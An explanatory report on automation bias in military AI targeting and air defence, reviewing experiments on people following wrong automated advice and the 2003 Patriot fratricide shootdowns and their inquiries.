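# Automation bias and the tracing of responsibility in military incidents involving AI

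## Over-trust in machines and the three questions asked after an incident

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the stakes warrant. Researchers have documented it among pilots, drivers and doctors. It has become a military concern because armed forces now use software to find targets and recommend what to do about them. When a person approves a wrong recommendation and people die, investigators may struggle to establish whether the machine, its data, its user or a commander caused the harm.

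In an invented case, a crew guards an airfield with a missile battery. Its radar picks up an aircraft coming in low and fast. The battery sends a coded radio question and gets no reply. Software compares the aircraft's height, speed and course with stored profiles, marks it as hostile on the operator's screen and recommends firing. The operator has about forty seconds. A list of expected friendly flights in another window shows a transport aircraft due at that minute, but the software has been right all week and the operator does not look. The operator approves the launch, and the missile destroys the transport, whose radio transponder had failed.

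### The terms

The software in this story is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. The battery also has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. The operator made a commission error by acting on wrong advice from an automated system. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alert. The operator would have made one by letting an attacking drone pass because the software had not marked it. The opposite of these errors is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an automated system's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, an operator might have a hunch that an aircraft is diving to attack and fire on it, even though the software has correctly marked it as friendly.

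These definitions largely follow Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They define over-reliance relative to the accuracy of the technology and the importance of the task, so heavy reliance alone does not count as bias. Kahn (2025), *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives a good example of warranted reliance. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The missile operator's approval step, by contrast, existed so that somebody would look at information such as the flight list.

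Both kinds of error can occur without AI and outside war. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Managers accepted the system's figures when it was far more likely that the figures were wrong. As an example of an omission error, the paper gives the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel and was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

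### What IFF and Maven do

The coded radio question in the invented case is IFF, identification friend or foe. An interrogator sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back one that identifies it, as the U.S. Air Force's *AWACS tests new identification system* explains. Mode 5, a military-only version, encrypts both the question and the reply, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office.

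An IFF reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. The transponder may be broken, and pilots sometimes switch theirs off to avoid revealing their position. Asia Times quotes a specialist's rule that a pilot needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before engaging. The invented crew had only the lack of a friendly reply and a software label.

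Maven is the US military's AI programme for finding targets in imagery and other data, begun in 2017. Palantir built the Maven Smart System platform around it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use the platform. The system combines feeds from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports on one map; the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in the video. A user can check the label, select a target and call up a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, compared by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same system. Language models let analysts type questions in ordinary English and search for patterns across thousands of detections.

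Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). How much the person does varies. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported after talks with the company in May 2026 that parts of the platform can run automatically, so that a person approves a target and the software makes the connection from sensor to weapon. Even in a fuller review, the person starts from what the software displays. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. An analyst given a ranked list of ten targets can reject any of them but will find it harder to notice what the list omits.

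The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official quoted in the article said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In March the Pentagon assigned oversight of the platform to its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The office has since become the SIO in a rebranding ordered by President Trump, which is covered in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

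In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven made correct identifications roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures during the Iran war, but they are out of date. CSIS reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the army exercises of 2023 and 2024.

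### Why people over-trust

Accepting a machine's recommendation takes less effort than checking it. An operator who accepts the label "hostile" does not have to weigh height, speed, course, radio silence and the flight list separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, and adds that some users regard the machine's judgment as better than their own.

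People also pay less attention to a machine that seems to be working well, which psychologists call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Experience does not prevent it, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites cases among experts as well as novices. Tesla's then president, testing Autopilot shortly before the 2016 crash, wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he was missing his exits while absorbed in messages and calls.

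The evidence that time pressure causes over-trust in machines is weaker than writers on military AI tend to assume, though it is the cause they cite most readily. In theory, a hurried person has less mental capacity to spare and so relies more on the machine. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites a 2008 study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. Perhaps rushed experts skip the machine's advice because reading and considering it also takes time. The fact that an operator had only forty seconds does not by itself explain why the operator agreed with the software.

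Shared responsibility can also lead to over-trust, because people tend to put less effort into a task when they believe someone else is doing it too. An operator can come to treat the software as a colleague who has already checked. In a targeting cell, the analyst may rely on the software, the operator on the analyst, and the commander on both. Planners can be affected too. Kahn warns that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, since placing a person in front of a machine does not automatically remove the risk. People who are free to reject advice often take it anyway. On one set of low-confidence questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants given AI suggestions adopted 61% of the wrong ones.

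### Why a more accurate system can produce more over-trust

Suppose an operator reviews 50 recommendations in a shift. If the software is right 80% of the time, ten are wrong (twenty at the 60% reported for Maven in 2024), and the operator learns on the first day to check. If the software is right 99% of the time, a wrong recommendation appears once every two shifts on average, and the chance of a shift without one is about 61% (0.99^50). At 99.9%, the average is one error in twenty shifts.

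An operator sees even fewer errors than that, because many mistakes in war are never discovered. If the crew hears about only one wrong strike in five, an operator whose software is 99% accurate gets a correction once in ten shifts, and learns from everything else that checking is a waste of time.

A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking reliable automation less often is partly reasonable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises engineering models of monitoring in which people look at information in proportion to its expected value and the effort of getting it. By that reasoning, a check that almost never finds anything is worth little, but the reasoning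 fails when the rare error kills people.

More accurate software can make operators complacent and still result in fewer missed errors, so complacency alone is not a reason for armies to prefer worse software. In an example with invented catch rates, 1,000 recommendations at 80% accuracy contain 200 errors, and an alert operator who catches 90% of them misses 20. At 99% accuracy there are 10 errors, and a complacent operator who catches half misses 5. Each error is five times as likely to be missed, but fewer are missed in total. The advantage disappears if the better software also produces ten times as many recommendations, because 10,000 recommendations at 99% accuracy contain 100 errors and the same complacent operator misses 50. CSIS gives a tenfold increase for the first day of the Iran war, when US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

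People often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes this to an expectation that machines perform flawlessly. The same expectation could therefore contribute to over-trust before the first visible error and algorithm aversion after it.

### Who did it, what failed, who answers

After the transport goes down, people will want to know who was responsible. Attributing responsibility can mean establishing who carried out the act, which part of the process failed, or who must answer for it, and each requires different evidence.

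Missile fragments, radar tracks and launch records can show who carried out the act. The battery's own side may know within minutes, while outsiders may have to work it out from wreckage. To find which part of the process failed, investigators need to know what data the software received, which version was running and what the screen displayed. Deciding who must answer for the incident requires law and military rules as well as facts, because it depends on what each person knew and was obliged to do.

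The answers can also point to different people. In the invented case, the operator fired and the transponder failed, but the person who must answer for the incident might be a commander who had told crews not to bother with the flight list. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director of the US command for the Middle East, told a panel that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", as Military Times reported. That settles in principle who answers, though some philosophers see a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Holding a commander responsible doesn't identify the fault, and a battery with the same fault can shoot down another transport the next day.

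US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems, lists causes of failure that include human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attack, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, but the list applies reasonably well to them too. Until investigators find the broken transponder, any of the following could explain the loss of the aircraft.

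| Where the error enters | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Sensor | The radar merged two aircraft into one track and gave the wrong speed. |
| Database | The battery held last week's IFF codes and rejected a valid reply. |
| Model | The software had learned from too few examples of transports flying low. |
| Display | The screen put the "hostile" label on the neighbouring track. |
| Operator | The operator saw the conflicting evidence and approved anyway. |
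| Order | A commander had told crews to treat every silent aircraft in the area as hostile. |
| Communications link | A warning about the transport arrived a minute late. |
| Enemy deception | A jammer drowned out the transport's reply. |

All eight look the same from outside, because in each one someone approves an engagement and a missile is fired at a friendly aircraft. A decision-support system is meant to reduce many inputs to one label, and the label does not show which input was bad. A missing IFF reply does not identify the cause either, since a dead transponder, an outdated code and a jammer can all leave the crew without a valid reply. Causes can also combine. For example, a late warning may do harm only because the codes were also outdated. Deception may start long before the engagement if an enemy has corrupted the model's training data, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that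 the resulting errors are difficult to detect afterwards.

Automation bias also makes responsibility harder to trace. If a log records only the operator's name and the time of the approval, investigators can't tell from it whether the operator spent the forty seconds on the flight list or never opened it.

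## Experiments on following wrong advice

Much of the laboratory evidence on automation bias goes back to the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who ran flight-simulator experiments with students and pilots in the 1990s. With Mark Burdick of NASA, they published *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of how people perform cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and half with only their instruments. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were always right, and warned the aided group that the aid was reliable but not infallible.

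*Automation*, a final report to NASA by Skitka, describes a task performed on a four-part screen. Each student used a joystick to keep a circle centred on a moving symbol, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge went into its red zone. The aid's messages appeared in the fourth part of the screen. The eight flights took a little over an hour in total and included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

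Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They responded correctly to 11 more of the events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer of the twelve that it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20 events in 100. This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which a missile crew cannot assume.

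The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, judging its instructions to be right about 82% of the time when they were right 94% of the time, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Pilots and doctors

Trained pilots have made the same mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots who used a traditional checklist. Aviation Today reports on another simulation, of a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the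 pilots of five other signs of a fire to look for, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions after a simulated flight were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who asks an operator what the screen showed before a shootdown may therefore get an honest but false answer.

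Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study of mammogram readings in which wrong advice from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice. But Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when an operator follows a wrong instruction without looking at the evidence against it, and strong automation bias when the operator sees that evidence and follows the instruction anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference to the machine as a higher authority. In the invented case of the missile battery, the operator who never opened the flight list showed the weak form. An operator who read the list,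 saw the transport on it and fired because the software said "hostile" would have shown the strong form. The error counts from 1999 cannot be used to distinguish the two forms, because they don't show whether students who followed a wrong instruction had looked at the gauge first.

Skitka's group thought that why people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the contrary evidence was to find. People who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to comply with a wrong recommendation when the evidence was in plain view. Attention mattered more than belief when the evidence took effort to obtain. Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias, because the operator had no real chance to check.

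### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

These studies dealt with civil aviation and medicine, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a military task on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the five harder rounds, one of the features they needed was completely hidden.

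After each answer, participants received advice from a supposed teammate and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. Besides these eight combinations, there was a ninth condition in which participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

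Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the adviser was a well-trained human. Among advisers still in training, however, they preferred the AI. People who had done well in practice were less likely to change their answer. Those with a perfect practice score did so after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

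The best-known result concerns knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn gave each person a combined score for factual knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it without knowing where it fails, and those who know more have learned when to check it.

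The curve is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because it shows how often people changed their answers, not whether they were right to. Someone who corrected a mistake on good advice counts the same as someone who dropped a right answer on bad advice. The 16% switching rate at the top of the scale could therefore reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. Few participants scored that high. Three-quarters were below about 0.31 on the scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

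An analysis in the paper's appendix does separate good changes from bad ones. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were for the better, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people use its advice well, at least when they are unsure of themselves.

Most participants had reason to be unsure, because on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right and guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice from a teammate who has supposedly had extensive training, so some of what looks like over-trust in this experiment was sensible.

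### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025, and describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilian group.

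The main comparison covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye.

| AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

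The adjusted rates are higher mainly because they count only the trials with wrong advice. The totals of 516 and 1,592 also include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. The advice was wrong about half the time, so excluding those trials roughly doubles the rates, to 7.8% for cadets (20 of about 258) and 18% for the public (143 of about 796). Kahn and colleagues then used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, which moved the rates slightly, to 8.3% and 18.2%. These are the better figures for how often people follow an AI when it is wrong. Their uncertainty ranges do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

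Even the adjusted rates may understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could only change the minds of people who had started with the right one. If participants were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, about 10% of the cadets and 35% of the members of the public who started with the right answer abandoned it. These are rough estimates. Many of the public's right answers must have been lucky guesses, which people have less reason to defend.

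The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues appear to have counted a rejection whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch. By that count, cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%. Cadets who could identify 77% of aircraft in practice are very unlikely to have given a wrong answer and refused to change it that often. In most of these trials, they had presumably already given the right answer. The 44% and 45% therefore do not show that people turn down good AI advice nearly half the time, and they poorly support the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

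The paper also reports how often people changed their answer after any advice, right or wrong, from a human or an AI. Its summary tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and it does not reconcile the two sets of figures. The rates for following wrong AI advice do not depend on either set.

According to the lower figures in the text, the cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to them. Neither description made much difference to the young public. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to evidence of testing as a sign that their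 trust was well calibrated, but the cadets had only been told about the testing. A contractor's claim that its targeting software had passed extensive tests might sway them in the same way, whether or not it was true.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They had more AI background than the public and were more enthusiastic about the technology's benefits, but they also worried more about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned the other way. Yet in the statistical model, only being at West Point predicted whether someone followed wrong advice; background and attitudes did not. (The model tested for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.) Military training might explain the difference, but so might the kind of person West Point admits, or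 the effort future officers put into a task about enemy aircraft.

The experiment also leaves out much of what a real crew faces. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the experiment could not measure omission errors. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, with no lives at stake and no fatigue. Serving officers or enlisted operators might behave differently from these students. The public survey dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, though they accept that some of the cadets' greater exposure to AI comes from tools that appeared in between.

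The cadets followed about 8% of wrong AI advice, compared with 65% for the students in the 1999 simulator. Differences in design probably explain much of the gap. The simulator students had a joystick to manage, and they used an aid that handled 88 of the 100 events properly for over an hour, which is long enough to form a habit. The cadets had a single task for ten rounds and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A Maven user normally starts from the software's label, which is closer to the 1999 setup, so the cadets' low error rate may not carry over to such a system.

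### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed experienced officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged 36 to 55. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented cases whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. The scenarios varied in the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the casualties it caused or prevented, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it and which other countries used it.

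On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Heavy civilian casualties had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47. Officers trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, and cared little whether China or Russia also had AI. Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically, contrary to what some earlier writers had claimed.

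These officers were describing their attitudes, which may not match how they would act. The pilots in the engine-fire simulation also gave careful answers on paper, after doing the opposite in the cockpit. The survey's scenarios were easier to judge than a real engagement, because each stated how precise the system was and how many civilians had died, which an operator deciding whether to fire doesn't know. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and sleep deprivation of a crisis. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" in strike systems with no human to hold accountable. That is reasonable, though a person supervising such an accurate system might grow complacent.

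### What reduces over-trust

Teaching people about automation bias has worked better than ordering them to check the machine. In a follow-up to the 1999 experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the same simulator, some alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they must. A third group got the same order to verify, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

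The students who had learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could verify. Students who were ordered to verify, without the explanation, followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The on-screen reminder had no significant effect either. The best training cut commission errors by about a third, but the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

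None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives the operator something to check. When the aid gives no alert, the operator has to keep watching every gauge, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. A military course on automation bias might therefore make operators more careful about the targets that software marks without helping them find the ones it misses.

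Pairs in Skitka's experiment made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring, but they also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other work. Armies often require a second person to confirm a strike. This result is a reason to doubt that the second approval catches many errors if both people are looking at the same recommendation and have other work to do.

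When Mosier and her colleagues made pilots in a simulator accountable for their decisions, it had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them check, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, the experiment gives little support to the idea that the prospect of blame will make operators check the automation.

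Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was only "friendly" or "enemy". A language model can add a fluent paragraph of reasons to its label, and an operator may find that more convincing without being any better able to check it.

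The review supports independent verification, whereas Skitka found that orders to verify did nothing. The difference is probably that people can ignore an order or a word on a screen, but not a step that the system makes them complete. For instance, the missile battery's software could keep the launch button locked until the operator opened the flight list and entered whether a friendly aircraft was due. That would use up some of the forty seconds, and an operator who did it hundreds of times could learn to click through it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools, which they call reflection machines and defeaters, that deliberately add this sort of friction. They expect each tool to reduce both weak and strong automation bias.

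The form of the advice also affects bias. According to the 2010 review of complacency and bias, as summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis, and when it does not show how confident it is in each case. A screen that shows "low, fast, no IFF reply, 60% confidence" leaves the operator more to think about than one that shows "hostile, engage". The drawback is that this thinking takes time, and armies buy these systems partly to save time.

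Reminders have a doubtful record outside the laboratory. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Four months later the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, notes that drivers could ignore the written instructions and opt out of some of the safety features. The paper recommends formal qualification standards for users, so that people know what a system can't do before they rely on it. Those standards would have to be updated as the software changes. At least one study found that drivers who began with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable, and an operator who moves from a good targeting tool to a worse one could do the same.

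## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Writers on automation bias often use Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, as their main military example. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets and killed the three airmen aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, uses Patriot to illustrate commission errors and to show how an organisation can build automation bias into its training and procedures.

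A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where soldiers watch the radar screens. Software classifies each object the radar tracks and marks it with a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

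In 2003 the Patriot batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado, 22 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry into what happened next.

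The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. On the ground, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The battery software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

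The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission. It concluded that a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some power failures might not be displayed in the cockpit. The crew therefore had no reason to use the procedures for returning without IFF.

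The battery also lacked the IFF codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded them. Its equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted signal, worked throughout. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a power failure might have stopped it from replying in either mode.

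The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. This may be why they lacked the Mode 1 codes. It also meant they could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their drills dealt with generic threats and spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

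Early accounts blamed the dead airmen. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who travelled with another Patriot unit, recalled in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that soldiers there first heard that the Tornado's crew were at fault. News reports claimed that the crew had failed to switch on their IFF. The board rejected that explanation and concluded that the navigator had not disabled the IFF, either by accident or on purpose.

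### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, as Fox News reported in *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

Nobody has publicly explained why the radar locked on to the jet. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, but gave no source. If that is true, the lock-on was not a case of an operator at the screen trusting the software too much.

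### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so they improvised a way to put a human in the loop. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile. Battalion headquarters accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command's finding that the reports made everyone "increasingly confident" they were seeing the same hostile missile.

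According to Hawley, the tactical director at headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. Riggs's sources told him that the soldiers could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the two interceptors launched before anyone had looked.

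Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. He says there was no missile, and that the interceptor's seeker found White's jet while searching for one. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how Patriot radars operating close together could create these "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened near Karbala, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, because interference between the radars had produced the track.

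The soldiers who fired did not realise what they had hit. Their screens showed a destroyed missile, and they celebrated. Reports conflicted at first about whether American or Iraqi fire had brought White down, so even the side that fired could not immediately be sure who had done it. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reports that Central Command later said it believed a Patriot was responsible.

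### What investigators could establish

The RAF board used the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries to establish the aircraft's height, the state of the battery's IFF equipment and much of what the crew did. The investigators of White's death had less evidence. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, and that soldiers had often complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. He thought it nearly impossible to reconstruct the events accurately.

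From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board examined all three incidents. Its public summary reports that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", but does not mention broken recorders. The full report is classified.

| Inquiry | Time until publication | What it left open in public |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board on the Tornado | Nearly 14 months | Exactly why the IFF failed |
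| Central Command on the F/A-18 | 20 months | Why the batteries identified a missile |
| Defense Science Board on all three incidents | 22 months after the Tornado | The exact causes of each |

Official accounts of the same incident also differed over what had failed. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, most of them concerning Patriot or the way the coalition managed its airspace. On the day Britain published that list, American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that the misidentification happened because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The American report did not mention the broad classification criteria or the missing communications equipment.

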